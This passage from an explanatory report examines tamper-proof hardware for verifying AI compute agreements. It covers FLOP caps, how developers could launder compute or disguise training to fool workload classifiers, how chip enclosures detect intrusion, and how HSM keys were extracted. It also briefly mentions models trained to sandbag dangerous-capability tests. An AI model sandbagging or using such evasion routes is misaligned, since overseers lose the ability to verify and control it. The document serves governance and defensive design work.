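A developer could train a model up to the cap, copy out the weights and load them into a reset cluster, falsely labelled as training data. The count would then start again from zero. Two clusters could also work on the same model in parallel and exchange results falsely labelled as training data.

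To prevent this laundering, the interlock could record the hash and size of any data that arrives without a log. An auditor who had inspected the data, perhaps by tracing the sources of a random sample, could sign that hash to confirm that people had produced it. Petrie and Aarne would allow small amounts of unexplained data as long as the log tracked the total. But a file's size is a poor measure of the computation that went into it, since a short set of answers may come from a model that used a very large amount.

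Another option is to require a delay, in which case the auditor only has to confirm that it saw the hash some months earlier, or the hash could appear in the history of a public blockchain. Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP and the delay is three months. A developer who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten successive runs with nine gaps between them, so the waiting alone would take 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne say 30, because they count ten restarts.) Clusters working in parallel have to exchange results constantly, so a delay of a few seconds might be enough to hinder them. The interlock could impose this delay by holding the data in a buffer.

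A long delay is a nuisance for honest developers, who would need an auditor's approval to train on last week's news, and it only slows down a cheat who is willing to wait. An updatable ruleset for this one cap would have to contain at least the limit, the length of the delay, the keys of recognised auditors and the allowance for unexplained data. The parties might want to revise any of these as models and methods of evasion change.

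### Four ways to check a workload

A FLOP cap is unusual because a short list of numbers is enough to check it. Rules about a model's architecture, training data or training method require more information, and Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to get it.

| Approach | Privacy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed logs for auditors | Low, as auditors see code, data and weights | High if auditors can repeat the work, but slow and labour-intensive |
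| Automatic classification | High, as the developer need not explain the work | Uneven, especially against unfamiliar disguises |
| Declared compute graph | High if the device does the analysis itself | Potentially high, but largely untested |
| Restricted programming framework | High | High for anything the framework makes impossible, if its code has no holes |

For an audit, the device takes snapshots of its memory at random moments and stores their hashes. The developer later hands over the matching snapshots, with the code and data that led from one to the next. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, rerunning parts of the work can verify practically every property of a training run. But the operator has to give the entire training record to a data centre that both sides trust. To limit what is disclosed, the logs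 could stay with the owner unless there is an incident, or regulators could receive them only after a delay.

Repeating the work exactly is difficult because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *OVIG* (2026) proposes a training check that tolerates honest differences of this kind, since exact replay is hard to achieve in systems built for speed. Exact replay has been achieved in some cases. *OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, presents a small model whose training anyone can replay one step at a time on ordinary hardware, with results that match to the last bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) does the same for inference, the running of a finished model, on four types of Nvidia GPU. An exact check gives a simple pass or fail, and a cheat can no longer blame a discrepancy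 on rounding, but the auditor still needs the private data. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* (2026) proposes cryptographic proofs that would keep the data secret, though *OVIG* judges that current proof systems require too much computation for routine large-scale training.

Automatic classification has the most experimental evidence behind it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on GPUs' own readings of power, temperature, memory use and similar signals. Across nine GPU models, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. They then devised 20 families of methods for disguising training. The classifier caught every disguise of a kind it had already learned, but only 43% to 87% of the hardest new ones, which exploited knowledge of an earlier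 version of the classifier. When disguised training was spread over several GPUs, it caught at least 99.6% of the runs, and frontier training always uses many GPUs. These results assume that the owner cannot falsify the readings, which a guarantee processor would have to ensure.

An external probe removes the need to rely on the GPU's own readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Their classifier detected training at least 99% of the time under three unfamiliar disguises. Under a fourth, which scattered small weight updates among ordinary inference, it detected training 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a check for the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises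 reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of GPU but fitted the detector only to declared, permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, and found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour. However, a single alarm is weak evidence for the rate, and inspectors could concentrate on alarms that occur on many GPUs at once. The detector also depends on a reference recording free of undeclared work. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set its threshold made one method of disguising training undetectable.

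These classifiers can expose training on accelerators that are supposed to be serving users, but they do not show whether a declared training run has exceeded its cap, so for that purpose they can only supplement a count. Petrie and Aarne point out that an updatable device can apply a new classifier to old logs, so covert cheating could be caught by detection methods invented later.

With a declared compute graph, the developer tells the guarantee processor about every operation and data transfer, and the processor reruns a random sample of them to check the declaration. The 2024 flexHEG memo suggested analysing such graphs for a maximum FLOP count. A declaration made in advance lets the device reject a forbidden job before it starts, but it cannot describe a program whose path depends on its data, such as a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to only some of its parts. Petrie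 and Aarne therefore recommend that ambitious research focus on declarations made while the program runs.

Such declarations could produce 1 gigabyte of data per second across 100,000 accelerators, if each accelerator performs 10 operations per second and each operation takes 1 KB to describe, as Petrie and Aarne assume. The rate of 10 operations per second may be far too low for some work. Singhania and colleagues timed one matrix multiplication of the kind found in a 70-billion-parameter model. It took 108 milliseconds at the size used for reading prompts, but only 0.6 milliseconds at the size used for generating text, fast enough for more than 1,600 per second. To keep the volume manageable, the devices would have to compress repeated sequences heavily and summarise them locally, as they do with FLOP counts.

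A restricted framework gives developers access to the accelerator only through an approved set of functions. It could leave out the functions needed for a forbidden job, or require the developer to enter the model's size before training begins. This approach avoids false alarms, but developers have to change how they work. Adapting a popular framework such as PyTorch would make the change easier, but the restricted framework could inherit weaknesses from code that wasn't designed to resist attack.

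### Limits of on-chip rules

Even a correct log covers only work done on devices that keep logs. An owner can prove that it has trained no model above the cap only by showing that all its declared work adds up to the full capacity of its data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for undeclared data centres as a separate task, which flexHEGs cannot do.

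Developers could also stay under a cap by training several modules separately and combining them later. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), each data owner trains an expert module alongside a frozen copy of a shared public model, and the modules then work together without joint training. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), researchers trained experts independently, averaged the shared parts that had diverged and briefly trained a router to choose between experts. The merged model did about as well in each subject as that subject's expert. This does not show that it would match a single model trained with all of the computation at once.

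If the merging takes place on flexHEGs, the logs show the combined total and the guarantee processor can block the merge. It can't do so if the weights have been moved to ordinary chips, or if the modules run separately and software elsewhere passes messages between them. Petrie and colleagues expect smaller experts to limit how capable the whole system can become, and they recommend conservative thresholds. They also propose that developers report the purpose of each run, so that regulators could look for suspicious groups of similar runs.

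Other aims cannot be turned into technical rules, since a chip cannot detect intent and safety has no precise definition. A device might be able to confirm that a developer used reinforcement learning, but that would be little help in judging whether the model is safe. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a ruleset could require automated tests of a model's behaviour at regular intervals and stop the training if a result was worrying. The device could keep the test questions secret from the developer and the weights secret from the tester. But a developer might train the model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues consider it a very difficult open problem to detect this while preserving privacy.

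## Can a hot, high-power accelerator be sealed?

A guarantee processor's reports can't be trusted if an attacker can reach its wiring, so the scheme depends on the enclosure around it. Engineers have sealed small cryptographic devices against tampering for decades. AI accelerators are harder to seal because each gives off a kilowatt or more of heat and exchanges data with neighbouring chips at very high speed. They also break down often enough that people will regularly want to open the enclosure for repairs.

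### Detecting an intrusion

The conductive mesh in the walls is a thin conductor that winds back and forth, leaving only narrow gaps for a drill. The detection circuit can measure the mesh's capacitance instead of its resistance. Capacitance is the amount of charge the mesh holds at a given voltage, and it depends on the mesh's shape and on whatever is close to it.

Another method uses radio. A signal sent inside the box bounces off the walls and components before it reaches a receiver, and a foreign object changes the pattern. This works even if the wall has holes for cooling. Petrie and Aarne note that the prototype they cite had been tested only with metallic probes. Glass or plastic tools might disturb the signal less.

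An attacker can also leave the enclosure wall intact and disturb the chip's voltage through the power supply, or try to heat or chill the whole box until the electronics malfunction. Petrie and Aarne therefore add sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage glitches, temperature and the rate of temperature change. They would spread these around the box and let each one trigger the alarm independently, so that disabling a single part wouldn't defeat the system.

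All of these methods need constant power, so the enclosure has a battery. In the 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues, losing the battery also triggers the response, because an attacker might otherwise drain it before drilling. But a battery that runs flat in a warehouse would then trigger the response too. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the battery could go outside the enclosure, to save space inside and make it easy to replace.

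A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids the battery by deriving a secret key from tiny accidental differences between one manufactured object and the next. In an enclosure PUF, that object is the enclosure's wall. When the device starts up, it measures the electrical properties of a mesh in the wall and calculates the key from them, so it doesn't have to store the key while it is off. If somebody has damaged the wall, the measurements change and the device can no longer calculate the key.

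Petrie and Aarne estimate that generating a PUF key might take seconds, while active sensing can respond in closer to a millisecond. This delay is a drawback because an attacker who breaks in while the device is running could use it to read a key already in use. The two methods therefore work best together, with the PUF protecting the device when it is off and active sensors protecting it when it is running.

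A PUF key is also exposed whenever the device reads it, because the key then passes along wires and sits in registers, where a microscopic probe or a laser might read it. Some PUFs can generate many keys, so the device need not keep reading the same one. This helps little with stored data, which the device has to decrypt with the same key every time. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach the wires without first destroying the wall that produces the key.

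### What the box does when it detects an attack

The mildest response to a break-in is to erase the device's data and keys, which protects model weights as well as attestations. The other parties also need to know about it, or the owner might put a compromised accelerator back into use. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device could frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone should investigate any device that stops sending it.

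Erasing keys does not necessarily disable the accelerator, which can still multiply matrices for an owner who no longer cares about attestations. The designers could encrypt something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware, so that losing the key also stops the chip. But an attacker who obtained the firmware once could unlock every device, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

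To stop an owner that has openly abandoned an agreement, the response has to ruin the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- **Antifuses** are tiny components that start as a break in a circuit and become a permanent connection when a high voltage is applied. Designers could scatter thousands or millions of them through the accelerator, and build the multiplication circuits so that they stop working once the antifuses have been set. Nearby capacitors could supply the energy even if the attacker had cut the power. This has to be part of the chip's design, so it can't be added to existing accelerators.
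- **A voltage surge** comes from large capacitors that charge during normal operation and discharge into vulnerable parts of the chip. The extra circuits are fairly simple and sit outside the accelerator die, which makes this the best of the three for retrofitting.
- **Nanothermite**, a reactive material that burns at very high temperature, could sit on the chip's surface until a small electrical pulse ignites it. Manufacturers could add it when they package the chip, without redesigning the die. It would leave no doubt that the chip was dead, but it complicates manufacturing and could be a safety hazard.

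Antifuses look the most practical for a new chip, though the 2024 report left open whether someone could quickly repair them with an automated focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. For early systems, Petrie and colleagues suggest a makeshift alternative in which the device wipes its memory and, optionally, the code it needs to start up. Although this would be easier to add than antifuses, it would probably also be easier to undo.

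A false alarm does more damage when the response is more destructive. If the device erases its keys, the owner loses any unsaved work, and somebody has to check the device before giving it new keys. If the device destroys itself, the owner loses the accelerator. Even if each box raised a false alarm only once in 100 years, a data centre with 100,000 separately sealed accelerators that self-destruct would lose about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day.

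Sensitive alarms are also difficult to use in accelerators, which can get very hot. Petrie and colleagues warn in their 2024 report that the heat may change how the sensors need to be calibrated. A failed coolant pump could look much like an attack with a heater. Loosening the thresholds would reduce false alarms but make real attacks harder to detect. Petrie and colleagues don't estimate the false-alarm rate, and say that enclosure designers should test it thoroughly and treat it as a priority.

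These costs help explain why the 2025 report keeps the alarm and its response separate from the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor has to accept firmware, licences and network data from outside, and any of these routes could contain a flaw. If the processor could also trigger the antifuses, a bug or stolen signing keys might let an attacker destroy every accelerator in a country at once. With a self-contained alarm, the same attacker could still make the guarantee processor block the accelerators, but the hardware would survive.

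Because of this separation, nobody can correct a badly set alarm by sending the guarantee processor new firmware. The separation also doesn't protect against sabotage on site. Someone who shut off a data centre's cooling might set off temperature alarms in thousands of boxes, so the sensors would have to distinguish a room-wide cooling failure from an attack on one device.

### Getting the heat out

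In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne put the most heat that one chip had to shed at 1,200 watts (W), for Nvidia's B200. Nvidia has reportedly raised the rating of the B200's successor, Rubin, from 1,800 to 2,300 W, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. The later Rubin Ultra is expected to reach 3,600 W, which Tom's Hardware says will require new cold plates or, for some uses, immersion in liquid. For a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling at 227 kilowatts (kW), and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives a maximum power consumption of 240 kW.

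The simplest idea is to put the wall directly on the chip and let the heat pass through it to a cooler outside. The temperature difference across a flat wall is

difference = power × thickness ÷ (conductivity × area).

Petrie and colleagues (2024) calculated the temperature difference across 2 cm of copper on an 820 square millimetre chip that gives off 700 W. Copper's conductivity is 401 watts per metre per degree, so the difference is 700 × 0.02 ÷ (401 × 0.00082), or just under 43 °C. With outside air at 20 °C, the chip would run at an acceptable temperature of about 62 °C. At 2,300 W, the difference across the same copper would be 140 °C, which is far too high. Doubling the area would halve that to 70 °C, which is still high because the coolant may already be warm.

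A millimetre of copper between the chip and the cooler would add only 7 °C, so a thin metal wall could work, but fitting a tamper sensor into it is difficult. Ordinary plastic conducts heat more than a thousand times worse than copper, so even a tenth of a millimetre of it would add hundreds of degrees. Petrie and Aarne therefore say that a wall there has to be very thin and conduct heat very well.

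If the cooler goes inside the box instead, the heat has to get out through the wall. For air-cooled machines, Petrie and Aarne propose openings filled with metal-coated foam. The foam lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, and a radio sensor checks that nobody has changed its shape. This could still suit older accelerators, but not the newest racks. *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, explains that the Rubin generation has no fans and uses liquid to cool every chip and networking component.

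The coolant pipes could run straight through the wall. By a rough calculation, a 2.3 kW chip would need a pipe about 6 mm wide, and a 227 kW rack would need one about 6 cm wide. This assumes that the coolant is water, flows at 2 metres a second and warms by 10 °C on its way through. Each kilogram of water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules per degree, so the chip needs about 0.055 litres a second and the rack needs 5.4 litres. The real coolant would need a slightly higher flow because it is one-quarter propylene glycol, according to DataCenterNews, and that mixture holds a little less heat than water.

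A 6 cm hole is wide enough for many tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a barrier in the pipe, similar to the foam, that lets liquid through but blocks instruments. The barrier would have to avoid clogging or slowing the flow too much.

Their other option is to keep the coolant inside the box in a closed loop. A heat exchanger at the wall passes the heat to a second loop outside without mixing the two liquids, so an attacker has no open pipe to follow. However, the exchanger works only if the liquid inside is warmer than the liquid outside. Parker gives 45 °C as the limit for the coolant in Nvidia's newest servers. If the exchanger needed a difference of 5 °C, the outside loop could be no warmer than 40 °C, which would lose part of the energy Nvidia saves by running its coolant hot. The inner loop also needs a pump, another part that can fail inside the sealed box.

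These figures don't rule out a sealed, liquid-cooled accelerator, and the closed loop looks like the best fit for current racks. But the case for it is still theoretical. According to the 2024 report, engineers could probably adapt existing enclosures to the heat, but specific designs still needed thermal calculations. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne described the options but reported no test of any enclosure at data-centre power.

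### How often the hardware fails

An enclosure that nobody may open is practical only if its contents rarely need repair. The best-known public failure figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributes about 78% of them, or about 327, to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The cluster had up to 16,384 GPUs, which ran for about 2,420 GPU-years in total, so the rate was about 0.13 faults per GPU-year. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have about ten faults a year.

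Those are 2024 figures for H100s. For comparison, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes larger clusters at Meta, and Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs over 55 days. The rates below follow from their counts, assuming eight GPUs per server in Meta's cluster of 32,000.

| Cluster | What was counted | Faults per GPU-year | Faults per year in 72 GPUs |
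|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, about 16,000 GPUs | Confirmed or suspected hardware faults | 0.13 | 10 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Hardware-related interruptions | 0.08 | 6 |
| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs | Failures from all causes | 0.29 | 21 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | GPU faults with an error code | 0.13 | 9 or 10 |

The highest figure includes software failures, so it overstates the need for repairs. The others suggest between six and ten hardware faults a year in a group of 72 GPUs. None of these clusters was a sealed rack, and Lablup's rate is based on only ten faults.

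A fault also doesn't always require opening the box. For all ten of its GPU faults, the standard remedy Lablup lists is to reset the GPU, reboot the machine or restart the job. A single bad machine can cause many interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

However, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed vendor repair. If those are percentages of servers with eight GPUs each, a group of 72 GPUs would have between two and five such failures a year. A sealed rack would then need opening several times a year, unless it could keep running without the broken parts.

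### Choosing where to put the wall

The wall could surround anything from one chip to an entire building. The table uses the fault rate from Llama 3 and the tray from Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, which hold 18 trays of four GPUs each, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026).

| Boundary | GPUs inside | Faults a year | Main advantage | Main drawback |
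|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 0.13 | Tampering probably needs microscopic tools | All the heat has to pass through the wall |
| Board | 1 | 0.13 | Operators can swap a faulty unit without opening it | Each type of accelerator needs its own design |
| Tray | 4 | 0.5 | Fits standard server dimensions | Fast links between trays cross the wall |
| Rack | 72 | 10 | Fast links between GPUs stay inside | One break-in exposes 72 GPUs |
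| Building | 100,000 | 13,000 | Quickest to set up | Staff work inside every day |

The rates for the chip and the board are too high, because they include parts that would sit outside these enclosures. In the cluster of 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attributed about 32% of interruptions to the GPUs and their memory. Much of the rest came from software and from other components, such as drives, cables and network switches.

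A small enclosure limits what an attacker gains from each break-in, and the factory can add it before anyone has a chance to divert the chips. But every connection that leaves the enclosure needs encryption, including the very fast links between GPUs. A rack-sized enclosure keeps those links inside, and it also suits a guarantee processor on the network controller. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be faster to design and deploy, because they do not have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. However, larger enclosures have more surface to defend and need more frequent repairs.

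The boundaries can also be nested, so that a wall around the rack makes it harder to bring delicate equipment close to a protected chip. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) combines shielded rack enclosures with a secure building whose entrances let people through one at a time. It is a useful model for layered protection, but it is designed to protect AI models from theft. Under a treaty, the owner might be the one tampering with the chips, so guards and doors under the owner's control would provide much less assurance.

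For a first system, enclosing a whole rack or tray looks more realistic because the enclosure can use standard dimensions. Enclosing each accelerator separately, which Petrie and colleagues favoured in 2024, is better for maintenance and limits the damage from a break-in, but manufacturers would have to design for it.

### Spare chips and supervised repair

A sealed rack could contain more GPUs than it needs, so that it keeps working as some fail. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which have spare memory to replace worn-out regions. Using spares is easier in a rack like Nvidia's NVL72, where all the GPUs connect through central switches, than in a grid like that of Google's TPUs, where traffic must be routed around each dead chip.

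The number of spares depends on how many faults are permanent. Suppose a rack needs 72 working GPUs after three years. If faults occurred at the Llama 3 rate and all were permanent, about 67% of the GPUs would survive, so the rack would have to start with 108, or 50% extra. If only a quarter of the faults were permanent, about 90% would survive and 80 GPUs would be enough, or 11% extra. These are averages, so a cautious designer would add a few more.

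Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. Spares could fit within the 20% limit if most faults are temporary, but not if most are permanent. Data centres already keep spare machines. Lablup had three among its 63 servers, about 5%, but its operators could repair a broken server and return it to service, which a permanently sealed rack does not allow. Spare GPUs also don't help when a shared part fails, such as a coolant pump or a switch. Designers would want to keep as many of these parts as possible outside the enclosure, or install two of each.

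The alternative is to open the box under supervision. Petrie and Aarne call for procedures that stop an owner from using maintenance to disguise tampering, but they leave the details to future work. Inspectors might first check that the enclosure was intact and have the device erase its keys. They would then watch a technician replace the broken part, compare the new part with a register, and reseal the box before issuing new keys.

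If the enclosure destroys its contents when opened, inspectors also need a way to disarm it. Anyone who stole that method could open every enclosure of the same design without triggering it. One precaution would be to require several parties to be physically present with separate keys, so that no one could disarm an enclosure remotely or alone.

The number of visits could be a bigger problem than the procedure. At the Llama 3 rate, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs in sealed racks would have about 37 hardware faults a day. Even if only a quarter of them required opening a rack, inspectors would have to supervise about nine repairs a day and would practically have to be stationed there.

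With one accelerator per box, the operator could replace a faulty unit and send it away unopened, so inspectors could work at a central repair facility. They would still have to account for every unit, because an owner who wanted to take a few hundred accelerators apart could report them as broken or lost, hiding them among the thousands that fail each year. A faulty unit should therefore come off the register only when inspectors have received it with its enclosure intact.

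## What do hardware security modules show?

The hardware security module (HSM) is the closest thing on the market to a sealed accelerator. It is a small tamper-protected computer that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them. When a customer types a PIN at a cash machine, the machine encrypts it and sends it to the bank, where an HSM decrypts and checks it internally and returns only a yes or no. The bank's staff and ordinary servers never see the PIN. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, keep their signing keys in HSMs because anyone with a stolen key could issue convincing certificates for fake sites. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, a marketing article from a manufacturer, also mentions central banks, securities depositories and cryptocurrency custodians as users of the strongest models.

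A guarantee processor would do a similar job, signing statements with a key that nobody around it can read. But under an AI treaty, the processor's owner may try to break into it, whereas a bank buys an HSM to protect its own secrets and wants to keep thieves away from it.

Postage meters are a closer precedent in this respect. They keep prepaid credit in a protected module, and the customer who has the meter could gain by tampering with it, though the most they could gain is free postage. NIST's *Modules In Process List*, which names products awaiting certification by the US standards agency, included postal devices from Pitney Bowes and Quadient in November 2026.

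### The four levels of FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which can be hardware or software. It has four levels, with these physical requirements for hardware:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque case with seals, coatings or locks that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong case or hard resin; opening a cover or door erases the keys |
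| 4 | A complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys at once, with protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages |

FIPS 140 level 2 is roughly what flexHEG designers call tamper-evident, and level 4 is roughly what they call tamper-responsive. A level 3 device reacts when someone opens its cover but doesn't have to detect someone drilling through its wall. A flexHEG designed to stop an overt adversary would need something like level 4 protection. It would also need a way to disable the accelerator. FIPS 140 has no such requirement because an HSM is useless to a thief once its keys are gone.

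To get a certificate, a manufacturer takes its product to an accredited laboratory, which checks the design documents and code against the standard and tests the physical protections. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the results. Manufacturers design many commercial HSMs to meet level 3. Thales TCT (2026), for example, announced in July that its Luna T-Series had reached that level.

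The current version of the standard is FIPS 140-3, which the US government approved in March 2019 to replace 140-2. It refers to two international standards instead of setting out all the requirements itself, and NIST says there are few major technical changes. One change concerns abnormal heat and voltage. Under 140-2, only level 4 devices had to deal with these conditions, and manufacturers could meet the requirement by testing alone. Under 140-3, level 3 devices must either pass such tests or include active protection, and level 4 devices must include the protection.

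Encryption Consulting also lists testing against non-invasive attacks as an addition at the higher levels. These attacks infer a secret from outside the case, for instance by measuring the device's power use. They are a particular concern for a guarantee processor, because the data centre's owner supplies its power and could measure it for years.

NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day government agencies could use 140-2 modules in new systems. After that, according to NIST's transition notice, the remaining 140-2 certificates would move to a Historical List. A certificate can move to this list without anyone having found a flaw. The IBM 4767, an older level 4 card, is there only because its certificate reached its end date, as NIST's *Certificate #3164* records.

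### IBM and Private Machines

IBM has made cryptographic coprocessors for decades. The current models are cards that plug into a server's PCIe slot and do sensitive work inside a tamper-responding boundary. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) gives the newest card, the 4770, an overall rating of level 4. IBM's security policy for the card describes how it meets level 4 in every applicable area of the standard.

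The ENFORCER R1, from the New York company Private Machines, is closer to a flexHEG because it encloses a whole small computer. According to NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021), any physical tampering with its level 4 enclosure immediately erases the secrets inside. The certificate covers four hardware versions, whose names match those of small Supermicro server motherboards. So a manufacturer has already put general-purpose computing hardware in a tamper-responsive enclosure and had it certified, although these boards are designed for low-power processors. HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, a promotional page from a software partner, claims that outsiders cannot reach the data "even with physical access and even when compelled", which goes well beyond anything FIPS 140 tests.

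In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, all from these two companies. The four were probably the 4770, the ENFORCER R1 and two versions of IBM's previous card, the 4769. NIST's *Certificate #4553* (2023) covers one version of the 4769, and the entry *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* in sec-certs' database of security certificates covers the other. NIST issued all four certificates under 140-2, so under NIST's schedule none of them should still be active.

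Their replacements have been slow to arrive. On 30 November 2026, NIST was still reviewing two versions of the 4770 under 140-3, and a laboratory was answering questions about Utimaco's CSe module, for which the company is seeking level 4. A second Private Machines product, the ENFORCER R2, was awaiting review in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. The November 2026 list does not name it but includes nine unnamed modules, so it may have passed, may have dropped out or may still be waiting. The overview of NIST's active list, which had 771 certificates in late November, omits security levels, so it cannot be used to count current level 4 devices. The figure of four is out of date, but level 4 has clearly remained rare.

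This is discouraging for anyone who wants certified flexHEGs soon. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. IBM has decades of experience with these cards, and the 4770 had held a level 4 certificate under the old standard since August 2023, but more than three years later it was still under review for the new one.

### How researchers got keys out of the IBM 4758

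Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the IBM and Private Machines devices they counted, but they note that an older IBM coprocessor was broken. The best-known case is the IBM 4758, whose enclosure had the highest FIPS rating of its time. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge showed how to extract its keys without opening the enclosure.

The weakness was in the software interface that banks used to give the device instructions. Each command was legitimate, but a dishonest employee with limited permissions could combine several to make the device release valuable keys under much weaker protection than they should have had. Inexpensive hardware could then break this protection by brute-force search. IBM responded by changing the software.

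The case is therefore mildly encouraging about enclosures but worrying about the commands and data that must pass through them. An HSM has a fairly narrow task, yet its designers overlooked what an insider could do with a sequence of permitted commands. A guarantee processor would have to accept firmware updates, licences, computation logs from other devices and perhaps declarations of entire training runs. Its owner would be entitled to send it many of these and could experiment indefinitely. A physical enclosure does not protect against this sort of attack, and an attacker could repeat a successful one on every device running the same firmware with almost no extra effort.

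Open designs should help, because outsiders can look for such mistakes before deployment. HSM makers mostly keep their physical security designs secret. Petrie and Aarne found little public information about how IBM's or Private Machines' products resist tampering, probably because the industry relies partly on attackers not knowing what is inside. Rival states could hardly accept a secret enclosure design, since it might contain a backdoor known only to its maker. A flexHEG's enclosure would therefore have to withstand attackers who have its design, and the record of existing products is limited evidence that one can.

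### Tamper sensors bonded to the chip

*The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (Obermaier and Immler, 2018) traces a shift in research from battery-backed monitoring towards enclosures that work as physically unclonable functions, so that damage to the enclosure destroys the key.

Chip makers have also started to build protection into the chip package. In most high-performance chips, the circuits face the circuit board and the bare back of the silicon faces outwards. Infrared light passes through silicon, so an attacker with the right equipment can observe the circuits from behind. In *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*, AMD acknowledges an attack of this kind on an older family of its field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). AMD considers the attack beyond what those chips were meant to withstand, and advises customers at higher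 risk to consider a tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosure.

In November 2026, AMD announced its tamper-resistant Versal TR chips. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that they have a second die, full of sensors, bonded across the entire back of the main one. If someone damages or removes the sensing die, the chip will not start. The chips also have two different detectors for voltage glitches, which attackers can use to make a chip accept unsigned firmware. AMD expects to supply samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028.

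A bonded die could help with one of the harder problems in sealing an accelerator, which is fitting a sensor between a hot chip and its cooler. Silicon conducts heat well, at roughly 150 watts per metre per degree. If a sensing die 0.1 mm thick covered an 820 square millimetre accelerator giving off 2,300 W, the temperature difference across it would be

2,300 × 0.0001 ÷ (150 × 0.00082) = about 2 °C.

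The bond between the two dies would add to this, and silicon conducts heat less well when hot, but the result is still far better than for plastic. The Versal TR devices are not a test of the idea at accelerator scale, because the fastest performs up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a fifth of an H100's rate.

Versal TR chips might be more useful as guarantee processors. Petrie and Aarne wanted a guarantee processor with about 0.5% of its accelerator's computing power, which for an H100 is about 10 trillion operations per second. A Versal TR would have more than enough computing power even for an accelerator ten times as fast, and it has programmable logic that auditors could inspect. But the rest of the chip is AMD's proprietary design, so a rival state would still have to trust an American company. The sensing die blocks attackers from getting in through the back of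 the chip, so it would probably also obstruct inspectors who wanted to examine the chip by shining infrared light through its back.

Refusing to start may not be enough either. It protects secrets that the chip decrypts at startup, but by itself it would not stop a chip that was already running when the attack began. A flexHEG would need the sensors to trigger a response immediately, and a larger enclosure to protect the memory and wiring around the chip.

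### From a few modules to thousands of accelerators

Much of the engineering in HSMs, including the sensors, key erasure and signed firmware, carries over to AI chips, but the scale does not. The table compares figures from Futurex, an HSM manufacturer, and from its *Excrypt HSM Datasheet* with those for current accelerators.

| | Hardware security module | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 55 W typical, 91 W maximum for a complete Futurex unit | 2,300 W for one Rubin GPU |
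| Size | A plug-in card, or a 17 kg box one rack unit high | A single board, or a rack of 72 GPUs |
| Repairs | The owner can replace fans, battery and power supplies | Many faults occur in parts that have to be inside the enclosure |
| Number at one site | Usually a handful | More than 100,000 at the largest |
| Gain from opening one | Possibly every secret that depends on its keys | One unrestricted accelerator, and any model weights it holds |

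A single Rubin GPU gives off about 25 times as much heat as the whole Futurex unit at its maximum, and Futurex is aiming only for level 3. The parts most likely to wear out are where the owner can reach them, which is worth copying. An HSM is also fairly easy to replace. If it erases its keys by mistake, a well-run bank restores them from a backup onto another module.

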